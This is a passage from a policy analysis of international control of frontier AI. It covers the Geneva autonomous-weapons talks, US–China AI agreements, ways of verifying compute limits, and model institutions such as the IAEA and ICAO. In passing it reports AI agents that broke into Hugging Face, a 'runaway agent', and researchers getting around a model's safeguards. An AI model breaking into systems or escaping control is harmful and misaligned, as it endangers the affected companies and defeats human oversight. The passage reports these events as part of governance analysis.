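| Saturday, about 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The conference adopted the last version shortly before 5:00 on 21 November. Government experts now have until 2028 to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. The change of verb to "elaborate" matters because states can elaborate almost anything, while a mandate to negotiate prohibitions would have committed them to working on a rule. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to agree to negotiations of any kind.

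Diplomats told the Guardian that Russia deliberately obstructed the talks, whereas the American delegation looked for a compromise. Løvold blames both countries. Both accounts could be right, since the American delegates may have helped find wording that everyone could accept, and it had to be weak partly to satisfy their own government.

The European states' positions are less clear. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici* ("Killer robots are already here"), a Romanian summary of the Guardian's report, lists European and NATO states, along with China and Iran, as open to a new protocol, but it also lists Britain, France and Germany among the countries that opposed a binding law. France may be in both groups because it was promoting a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions.

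Some of the objectors argued that existing humanitarian law is enough, because it already forbids attacks that don't distinguish soldiers from civilians, whatever the weapon. It is also hard to define which weapons a treaty should cover, because warships have for decades carried guns that fire automatically at incoming missiles, and few people want to ban those. Supporters of a treaty answer that a machine that picks its own human targets raises a new problem, since it may be unclear who is responsible for a wrongful death. Brazil's delegate added that armies already use such weapons, so the rules are late.

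Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted what it saw as a missed opportunity. The Red Cross's view seems more accurate, because any party can still block a binding text at the end of the two years.

States that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the CCW, as states did in 2008 to ban cluster munitions. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. A treaty on frontier AI without these three countries would leave out nearly all the companies it was meant to regulate.

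An agreement on frontier AI could also be easier to reach in one respect, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. Those two governments could achieve a great deal without asking 126 others, and Russia would have no veto. The Geneva result is therefore better evidence about the American position than about whether such an agreement is possible.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

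Biden administration and Chinese officials held talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. During President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to hold a formal dialogue on AI, as the South China Morning Post (2026) reported. Xi Jinping's return visit in September produced a written text from each government. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House's fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), uses almost the same wording but calls the technology "super intelligence".

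An incident channel between the US and China could be quite useful. If agents like the ones that broke into Hugging Face attacked a Chinese power company, Beijing might well suspect the American military, and a quick call could prevent retaliation. But Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to report. Washington also can't warn Beijing about an incident it doesn't know about, and OpenAI didn't notice suspicious activity on its own systems until six days after Hugging Face cut off OpenAI's agents.

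Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The reported agreement to keep people involved in military decisions is based on what Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks includes it. On this point, China's written account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports only that Xi called for the two countries to make sure that AI always remains under human control.

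| Point | Where it is recorded | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue and incident channel, September | Written accounts from both governments | An agreement, without details of when to use the channel |
| Memorandum on military crisis communication, September | China's written account | A promise to conclude one "as soon as possible" |
| Sharing methods for testing models before release | Bessent's prepared remarks of 10 November | Something he expected the dialogue to cover |
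| AI should remain under human control | China's written account of 19 November | Xi's own position |
| People must be involved in military decisions | Bessent's interview of 20 November | An oral report of an agreement |
| "Joint guardrails" on AI | Trump's remarks to reporters on 20 November | An announcement without published content |

Bessent's account also leaves the scope of the military agreement open. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. The first wording would require somebody to be involved every time software picks a target, while the second would allow a general to approve an operation and leave the targets to the software.

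The difference matters because current wars move so fast. Antena 3 reports that the Pentagon hit more than 1,000 targets on the first day of its war with Iran. One officer approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each. A larger staff would have more time per target, but officers who approve a computer's suggestions under pressure could easily end up signing off on everything, like the benefits official.

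*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. In a more modest precedent, Xi and President Biden affirmed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account. If the Shenzhen agreement is what Bessent described, it is broader, but it is also much less certain.

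Neither Trump nor Xi has offered to slow AI development. Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead" and saw no conflict between competing on AI and keeping people in military decisions. The two are probably compatible, since a country can train the largest model in the world and still require an officer's approval before a strike. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations, but he wouldn't accept rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). He would probably reject a ceiling on training on those grounds, because investors value AI companies largely for the models they expect them to build.

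The next opportunity is the G20 summit on 14 and 15 December at Trump National Doral, a resort near Miami owned by the president's family (WLRN, *The G20 summit is coming to Miami*, 2026). Trump says that Xi will attend (Argumenty i Fakty, *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами*, 2026). Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov will lead Russia's delegation in place of Vladimir Putin.

Nothing known about the G20 agenda suggests that it will include a limit on AI. According to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*, the United States has cut the group's 16 working groups to four tracks and built the programme around deregulation, energy and new technology, which includes innovation in AI. The two presidents could still put Bessent's account in writing, which would be the easiest sign of progress to check.

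### Research on whether treaties work

Even if states signed a treaty, it might not change what they do. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022) reviewed 224 evaluations of international treaties, on subjects from human rights to fishing, and found that the treaties had mostly failed to produce their intended effects. Treaties on trade and finance were the exception. In the other fields, the only design choice that showed promise of making treaties more effective was an enforcement mechanism, a way to impose consequences on states that break the rules.

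This kind of research is difficult because states choose which treaties to join, and they often join those that ask for what they already do, so the treaty changes little. States may also accept enforcement only where they already intend to comply, which would make enforcement look more effective than it is. An average over such different subjects also hides some great successes, such as the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which has eliminated almost all production of the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

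The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with countries that had not joined. A treaty on frontier AI could similarly restrict trade in advanced chips, which nearly every developer has to buy from a handful of suppliers. The comparison is weaker on cost, because companies soon found affordable substitutes for the chemicals, while a government trying to win an AI race has no satisfactory substitute for a frontier model.

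No court or police force could punish the United States or China if either broke a treaty on AI. The realistic penalty is that the other country would resume training too. That can deter cheating if both countries prefer a mutual limit to a race, but only if each discovers the other's cheating in time.

### Why large training runs are hard to hide

How long a state could cheat depends heavily on the size of the training run. One example is a run of 10^26 FLOP, the threshold in California's law, on chips that each perform 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the H100's peak speed.

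10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

Ninety days contain about 7.8 million seconds, so finishing in that time takes about 32,000 chips. At 2025 prices, they would cost around $1 billion. With their servers and cooling, they would draw about 45 megawatts, which is more than 35,000 American homes use. A site like that needs a substation and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph, and utilities, builders and chip suppliers would know about it.

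A violator could use fewer chips for longer, but with a tenth as many, the same run would take about two and a half years, and other developers would probably have overtaken the model by then. Newer chips would help more. If each were five times as fast, 6,400 would be enough, so a treaty should count computing power and not just chips.

Autonomous weapons are much harder to check. A drone that picks its own targets can look exactly like one that waits for an operator's command, and an army could switch between them with a software update. Diplomats have spent more than a decade on a rule for these weapons, although it is the AI rule that inspectors would find hardest to verify.

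But from the outside, a data centre training a model looks much the same as one running a model to answer customers' questions, and many data centres with 32,000 chips do the latter all day.

### Checking chips, buildings, workloads and staff

Inspectors could start with chip registration. Only a few factories can make the most advanced AI chips, so each chip could get a unique ID there, and its owner would have to report every sale, move or disposal. Inspectors would then visit a sample of owners and count their chips. They could use the register to estimate how much computing power each country had and where it should be.

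A chip register would miss chips that smugglers had moved or that a state had made in an undeclared factory, and owners of chips sold before the treaty might not declare them. If the world had ten million advanced chips and the register missed just 1% of them, the missing 100,000 would be enough for three training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once. Someone would still have to bring those chips together and find the electricity to run them.

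During a **data-centre inspection** at a declared site, inspectors would compare the chips with the register, examine the power supply and the connections to other sites, and install seals or cameras. For undeclared sites, they would need satellite images, electricity records and a right to visit at short notice. If a treaty gave a state three months to prepare for a visit, a 90-day training run could finish before inspectors arrived.

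Governments would resist inspections most at military and intelligence sites. Neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's inspectors into a classified data centre. But if the treaty exempted those sites, a government would put a forbidden training run there. A developer could also split a run among several smaller buildings connected by fast links, which would slow the run somewhat but make each building look less suspicious.

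**Workload checks** are meant to show what the chips have been computing. Developers regularly save copies of a model's weights during training. Inspectors could pick two consecutive copies at random, repeat the training from the first to the second on the data the developer declared, and check whether the result matches the second copy. If it doesn't, the developer probably did something other than the training it declared. Chips or network equipment could also keep tamper-resistant records, so that inspectors could account for all the time the chips had been running.

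Random checks can be surprisingly powerful. If a developer used 5% of its chip-time for a secret run and inspectors checked 60 independently chosen stretches, the chance of missing it every time would be:

0.95^60 ≈ 0.05

So the inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one undeclared stretch, if they recognised it. Recognising it is harder, because reinforcement learning uses much of its computing to have the model write answers, which looks a lot like serving customers. Even an honest repetition of a training run gives slightly different results because of rounding on the chips, so inspectors have to allow a margin of error, and someone may learn to hide undeclared work within it. Inspectors who can repeat a developer's training could also steal its methods, unless they repeated it on equipment that both sides trusted and nobody could take data from. Engineers have designs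 for parts of such a system, but rival states have never used one on a frontier developer.

All three methods depend on finding the hardware, whereas **whistleblowing** depends on the staff, and a frontier training run usually needs hundreds of people. If each of 500 employees had an independent 1% chance of reporting a secret project, the chance that at least one did would be over 99%. But a government running a secret project would choose staff who were loyal or frightened, so their decisions wouldn't be independent. In 1986 the technician Mordechai Vanunu gave a British newspaper photographs from inside Israel's nuclear weapons programme. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. An agreement could offer whistleblowers asylum and money, but it couldn't do much for relatives who stayed behind.

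One side can also use a false report as an excuse to leave the treaty, so inspectors would need to follow up a tip with a visit before either government reacted.

The methods cover some of one another's gaps. A state that hid chips from the register would still need electricity to run them, and staff at a disguised building could still report it. How reliable the system has to be depends on the purpose of the limit. If two countries want to slow a race, catching most violations within a few weeks may be enough, because a small secret lead isn't worth the risk of ending the agreement. For people who think a single superintelligence could kill everyone, the system has to catch every serious attempt, which no arms control inspectorate has ever been able to guarantee.

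### How a fixed ceiling erodes

Better training methods make all of this harder, because they allow slightly more capable models each year under a fixed compute limit. The MIRI proposal assumes a threefold improvement each year. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated a similar rate in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a factor of 2.8 a year. Their range of 5 to 14 months corresponds to annual factors of 5.3 to 1.8. The table shows how much compute would be needed in later years to match a model that needs 10^25 FLOP today, and how many chips could do that training in 90 days.

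| Years from now | Threefold improvement a year | Chips | Sixfold improvement a year | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 540 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 360 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 90 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^23 | 120 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 15 |

Sixfold is slightly above the range in the study, but developers now use AI to look for better methods, and the estimate leaves out gains from post-training. If the ceiling stayed at 10^25 FLOP, a developer could legally build more capable models every year. After three years of threefold annual improvement, a training run at the ceiling would produce a model as capable as one that takes 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP to train today.

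States could lower the ceiling each year to keep up. That works for a while, until the permitted run becomes too small to find. Suppose inspectors can reliably detect clusters of more than 16 chips, the size above which the MIRI draft requires registration. Sixteen chips perform about 5 × 10^22 operations in 90 days, which is 200 times less than 10^25. A falling ceiling would reach that level after:

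ln 200 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.8 years, or ln 200 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 3 years

Long before then, the ceiling would affect universities and ordinary companies that have no interest in superintelligence. So a compute ceiling seems better suited to delaying superintelligence by several years than to preventing it permanently.

The erosion could be slower than this under a treaty. Researchers often need large experiments to find out which methods work at scale, and a ceiling would rule those out. The MIRI draft would also restrict the research itself, which is much harder to inspect because a good idea can be written down in a notebook. A treaty could also combine the ceiling with tests of what models can do, or with a measure such as perplexity, which already reflects better pre-training methods. Developers would then have to stop at whichever limit they reached first. Even after the ceiling had stopped being a good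 measure of danger, inspectors could still use it to decide where to look.

Any limit on computing would also have to cover work done after pre-training. Otherwise a developer could end pre-training just below the limit, call the remaining training something else and continue.

### The lag of open-weight models

Open-weight models put a second time limit on any agreement, because their capabilities follow those of the best closed models after a delay. In 2024, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In 2025, using its own index of capabilities, it estimated an average lag of about three months. The two estimates use different measures, so the gap may not have shrunk that much, and a model can do well on public tests without matching its competitor in ordinary work. But a lag of between a few months and about a year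 seems a reasonable assumption.

Governments have little time between learning that a closed model is dangerous and finding a similar one on the internet. The experts in Geneva have two years just to draw up an instrument. If diplomats took as long to negotiate over a particular frontier model, anyone with enough chips could probably run an equally capable one before they finished.

If a ceiling on training covered both open and closed developers, the lag between them would end once the open developers reached the ceiling too. But if a state with a capable open-weight developer stayed outside the agreement, that developer's models would eventually exceed the ceiling and spread into member states as ordinary downloads. China's participation matters both because of its own use of AI and because its companies publish many of the best open models.

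Inspectors can do little about model weights that are already public. Someone who downloads a model benefits from all the computing used to train it, and may need only a small cluster to improve it. A treaty could count the original training towards its limit on computing, so that retraining a large open model would be illegal however few chips it took. But people could still do it at home undetected.

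## Which institutions would be responsible

Any limit that states agreed on would need institutions to assess the science, set thresholds, test models, verify that developers comply, enforce the rules and respond to incidents. National and EU authorities hold nearly all the legal power to do these things today. International bodies can study AI and bring governments together, but none can inspect a frontier developer. Twenty countries and the European Commission want UN members to consider an institution that might be able to do so.

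### The Finland–Norway call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched the proposal on 21 September 2026. The text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is about a page long and makes three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before release and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
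2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

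The text would make testing "mandatory" but doesn't specify who would compel a company that refused. To "enable" verification could mean sending inspectors or only approving national ones. The institution would call a meeting when a model crossed a threshold, but the text doesn't specify what the meeting could decide. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* notes that the text also doesn't call for a slowdown.

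The 22 original signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya and South Africa. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Almost all the leading developers are therefore based in countries that did not sign. The call remains open to other leaders. Stanciuc counted 21 countries a day after the launch. One more may have joined by then, or she may have counted Finland twice because its president and prime minister both signed.

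On 9 November French President Emmanuel Macron held a meeting that ended with the "Paris call", which cites the September call among its foundations. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as signatories. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and a public repository for non-sensitive results. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) adds that developers promised to include ways to interrupt their models, and that governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers.

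Britain, Japan and the US Treasury Secretary took part in the Paris meeting, but none of the three governments signed that day. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could monitor models in different ways. The French presidency specified no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The next major opportunity for a global agreement may be Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, when Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to broker one.

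UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed the September call the day it appeared. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue both the call and the risk framework Guterres asked for in November.

Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, says in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global agreement would take years to negotiate while companies carried on. He wants the EU and the United States to enforce existing AI and hacking laws now, with prison sentences for executives and fines in the billions. Governments could do this while negotiating an agreement. But hacking laws apply after a break-in, so they wouldn't stop a company from training a model likely to cause one.

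International lawyers tend to be more optimistic about treaties. In *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, Koh and Walton (2026) argue that the company leaders' own warnings require urgent international legal efforts. Silja Vöneky, a law professor in Freiburg, says in Sonntagsblatt's *KI-Rechtsexpertin Silja Vöneky* that lawyers can turn almost any agreed goal or red line into reasonably watertight rules, but she thinks the political will is missing.

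The table sets out who does each job now and who might do it.

| Job | Who does it now | Legal power | Proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing the science | UN scientific panel | None over states or companies | Closer cooperation from companies and safety institutes |
| Setting thresholds | Lawmakers in the EU and some US states; the NSA; companies | Binding in the EU and those states | A UN institution |
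| Testing models | Companies; national AI institutes | Mostly voluntary; the European Commission can insist | A common evaluation framework; a US review agency created by statute |
| Verifying compliance | European Commission; private auditors in Illinois from 2028 | Regional or local | International inspectors |
| Enforcing | European Commission; US state attorneys general; US Commerce Department; China's internet regulator | Fines, export licences, withdrawal or refusal of a launch | Licences for development; exclusion from markets |
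| Responding to incidents | Companies; government offices that receive their reports | Duties to report | Shared reporting and early warning |

### Assessing the science

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its mandate goes back to the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024, according to a UN timeline. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity for three years. They summarise existing research in an annual report and in shorter briefs, and they may not prescribe policy or cover military AI.

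The panel has no right to see a company's data. When it published its first brief, Guterres could only encourage frontier laboratories and safety institutes to engage with it (Asianet Newsable, 2026). The General Assembly also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting where governments, companies and others discuss the panel's findings but can't pass binding rules. It was meant to start in Geneva in July 2026 and move to New York in 2027.

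People often compare the panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which two UN agencies set up in 1988. Hundreds of scientists review published research for the IPCC, which does none of its own, and government delegates then approve the summary line by line. This process is tedious, but it makes the findings hard for a government to dispute later. A similar shared account of AI's dangers would help negotiators.

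The IPCC's pace would be too slow to be useful for AI. Its sixth assessment took eight years, from 2015 to 2023, and eight years ago OpenAI had not yet released GPT-2. The UN panel works much faster, and published its first brief about ten weeks after the Hugging Face break-in. Getting evidence is a harder problem for the panel, because much of the best evidence about frontier models is on the developers' own servers, whereas climate scientists can measure the atmosphere without asking an oil company.

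### Setting thresholds

No international list specifies the AI abilities at which a developer must stop or report. Lawmakers in Europe and the United States set thresholds based on amounts of compute, the NSA has a classified test of hacking skills, and companies write their own definitions of danger.

Countries agree on minimum rules for civil aviation without a world regulator. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), established by a 1944 treaty, has 193 member states. Its council adopts safety standards by a two-thirds vote, and a state that can't follow a standard must tell the others how its own rules differ. Each state certifies its own aircraft and airlines, and the others must recognise those certificates if they meet the minimum standards. An AI institution could likewise set thresholds and leave national authorities to apply them. That would answer part of the sovereignty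 objection, because a country's own officials would still oversee its companies.

ICAO's standards work because engineers know a lot about why aircraft crash. They can bend a wing until it breaks and write a rule with a safety margin. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether a model will stay under human control, so an AI council might vote on a threshold based on the wrong measure.

China prefers a different institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization. It proposed the body in July 2025, the first major power to make such a formal proposal, according to Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law. In July 2026 the Russian lawyer Kira Sazonova told the state broadcaster Vesti that the organisation had been established in Shanghai the week before, with Russia and China taking part, and would work on standards for controlling AI. China has presented it mainly as a way to share technology,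 help developing countries and coordinate rules, rather than to inspect laboratories.

India has joined neither the Chinese organisation nor the Finland–Norway call. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) argues that India should use its position now to help define an "incident" and a "capability threshold", before the US and China settle the definitions on their own. If two rival bodies set different thresholds, a developer could train its models wherever the looser threshold applied.

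### Testing models

Developers do most of the testing themselves. The best-known outside tester, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), has no statutory power to demand a model and relies on companies to provide one. Its American equivalent, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), also depends on agreements with companies. CAISI was called the AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is in a stronger position because the Commission can require access to a model on the EU market.

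National institutes cooperate through a network that governments agreed to form in Seoul in May 2024. The UK Government said the network's members would share information about models' abilities and risks and monitor specific harms and incidents. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members include the United States, Britain, Japan and the EU, but not China. They have tested models together to compare their methods, and the Paris signatories want the network to help make results comparable between countries. The network can't order a test or tell a company what to do about a bad result.

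The June shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 shows what can happen without an agreed procedure. Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the model's safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. About 24 hours passed between the discovery and the order, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). It isn't publicly known whether anyone independent had confirmed Amazon's claims by then.

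Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with its own emergency powers. The agency and US allies could eventually recognise each other's tests. Critics would expect AI companies or the president to capture such an agency. Rasser replies that the present system is worse, because one company's unconfirmed claim about another's product led to a worldwide shutdown. His reply is persuasive if the statute requires the agency to give reasons for its decisions and lets companies appeal. An agency that could act in secret might make the same mistakes.

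### Verifying compliance

Støre compared his proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). President Eisenhower proposed an atomic agency in December 1953, and the IAEA began work in 1957. But states without nuclear weapons did not start accepting a general duty to put all their nuclear material under its inspection until the nuclear non-proliferation treaty took effect in March 1970, more than 16 years after Eisenhower's proposal. At the same pace, an AI institution that started in September 2026 would get comparable powers around the end of 2042.

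Under a safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and inspectors check the declaration. They install seals and cameras, take samples and do some simple bookkeeping:

Missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 200 kg, ships 180 kg and has 517 kg left.

500 + 200 − 180 − 517 = 3 kg

The inspectors would want an explanation for the 3 kg, since the IAEA counts 8 kg as roughly enough for a bomb. Measurement error may account for it, or someone may have taken the material.

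The same bookkeeping would work for a register of AI chips but not for a model's weights, because a thief can copy the weights and leave the developer's stock unchanged.

Another difference, which matters more politically, is who has to accept inspections. The non-proliferation treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to accept them. The five recognised nuclear powers allow some inspections voluntarily, but not of their weapons programmes. An AI agreement would instead have to require inspections in the countries that are furthest ahead, the United States and China.

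The Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which Vöneky suggests as another model, may therefore be more relevant than it sounds. It reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes and lets states inspect one another's research stations without warning. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted this during the Cold War. Inspections were easier to accept there because the stations held few secrets, whereas an inspector inside an AI company might see methods worth billions of dollars.

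Two law professors, Martin and Kelly (2026), are more hopeful about the United States and China, the countries that matter most. In *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, they argue that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for both. In the second part, *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier* (2026), they argue that states can constrain the development and release of frontier models in ways that allow verification, reporting and independent audits. The two claims depend on each other, because reliable inspections could make restraint rational for a government that would otherwise race for fear of being cheated. But inspections can have this effect only if neither government prefers winning the race to mutual restraint. President Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins suggests that he might prefer winning.

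### Enforcing the rules

If a state breaks its safeguards agreement, the IAEA's board can report it to the UN Security Council. The board reported Iran in February 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions that December. Most frontier AI models come from the United States and China, which can both veto Council sanctions. The same procedure for AI could therefore lead to sanctions against almost any country except those two.

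Aviation's method is more promising. ICAO can't fine an airline, but a country can refuse to let its planes land. The EU bans airlines it considers unsafe, and the United States stops airlines from adding American routes if their home country's safety oversight is too weak. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, calls on every country to do something similar for AI by licensing companies before they develop or release a model, and barring those that can't meet basic safety requirements from its market. The EU is rich enough that losing access to its market would hurt an AI company. But the company could still get a great deal of value from running a model on its own servers, whereas an airline earns nothing from a grounded plane.

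In the United States, enforcement is moving closer to the intelligence agencies. Trump answered calls for safeguards by announcing an "AI Force", now called the Super Intelligence Force, and in October he chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. Here "super intelligence" means AI in general. Congress has given the force no powers of its own, so it would have to work through other agencies, such as the Commerce Department, which administers export controls. In *Locked Down*, Leicht sees a wider shift of control over AI policy from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies. These agencies are good at judging foreign threats and protecting secrets, but they are badly placed to reassure foreign governments, which would have to take their findings about American models on trust.

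### Responding to incidents

After a serious incident, a developer may have to report to the EU, California or both, and soon to New York as well. These regulators can easily get different accounts of the same event. The EU's definition of a "serious incident" also fits frontier models badly. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes an incident that might not count because it causes no physical damage. The Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines that count serious cybersecurity breaches, but the guidelines only interpret the law, and a court could disagree.

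The scope of the US–China incident channel is even vaguer. The Tribune compares the channel with the 1963 hotline, which worked because American and Soviet officials both knew what a nuclear incident looked like. American and Chinese officials have no shared understanding of what an AI incident looks like.

ICAO's rule for investigating crashes is the part of its system that would transfer best. The country where an aircraft crashes leads the investigation, and the countries of the airline and the manufacturer can send representatives. The investigators publish early findings within about a month if they can, and they aim to prevent the next accident, not to decide who pays. After the July break-in, OpenAI set the limits of METR's investigation. An independent body with aviation-style powers could have set its own limits and also looked into the training. It would still need someone to report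 the incident, and a runaway agent is much easier to hide than a plane crash.

### A model that crosses a threshold before release

Suppose the developer of the example model trains a successor with four times the compute, or 1.44 × 10^26 FLOP. Three weeks before the planned release, the developer's testers find that the new model can guide an untrained person through making a dangerous pathogen.

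Today the company decides what happens next. If it has a safety framework, the framework probably requires it to add safeguards or delay the release, and California could sue if the company didn't comply. But the finding isn't a critical safety incident under California law, because nobody has been hurt and the model hasn't deceived anyone, so the 15-day reporting deadline doesn't apply. The state may learn about the danger only from the company's next regular summary of the risks from internal use.

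If the company planned to sell the model in Europe, it would already have notified the European Commission. The Commission could ask for documents but couldn't yet withdraw the model.

In Washington, the company could offer the model for voluntary review. CAISI or the NSA might confirm the result, and officials might then ask for a delay. They asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6 in June, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. If the company refused, the Commerce Department could send another export letter. That would keep the model from foreigners, but it would not stop an American from using it to make a pathogen.

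Nobody would have to tell other governments about the danger. The UN panel might describe it in a brief some months later. Meanwhile, a competitor could be three weeks from releasing a model with the same ability and not have tested for it.

Suppose the institution proposed in the Finland–Norway call exists and the United States has joined. The call doesn't describe how the institution would work, so these details are invented. The treaty lists the ability to help with pathogens as a threshold, and independent evaluators must report a model that reaches it to their national authority within two days. The authority has five days to repeat the test and inform the institution. Within another ten days, inspectors check that the company has stopped further training and secured the weights. Member states meet by day 30 and agree on the safeguards the company must show before release.

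The main benefit is that other developers would hear about the danger and could test their own models for it. If open-weight developers were about three months behind, governments would also have about 60 days after the meeting to tighten screening of DNA orders and warn hospitals.

The plan could fail at several points. The national authority might want the model for its own defence ministry and call the test inconclusive. If a notice to all member states named the company, every spy agency would know whose model weights were worth stealing, so the institution would have to describe the danger without identifying the company or explaining how it built the model. The states might also disagree when they met on day 30. If they had to decide by consensus, a single government could block any decision, as Russia did in Geneva.

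If the United States stayed out, the institution might first learn of the model from the company's launch announcement. Member states could then keep it off their markets until evaluators had examined it. The company would then have a commercial reason to give evaluators access earlier next time, but its staff might already have been using this model for months before the launch.
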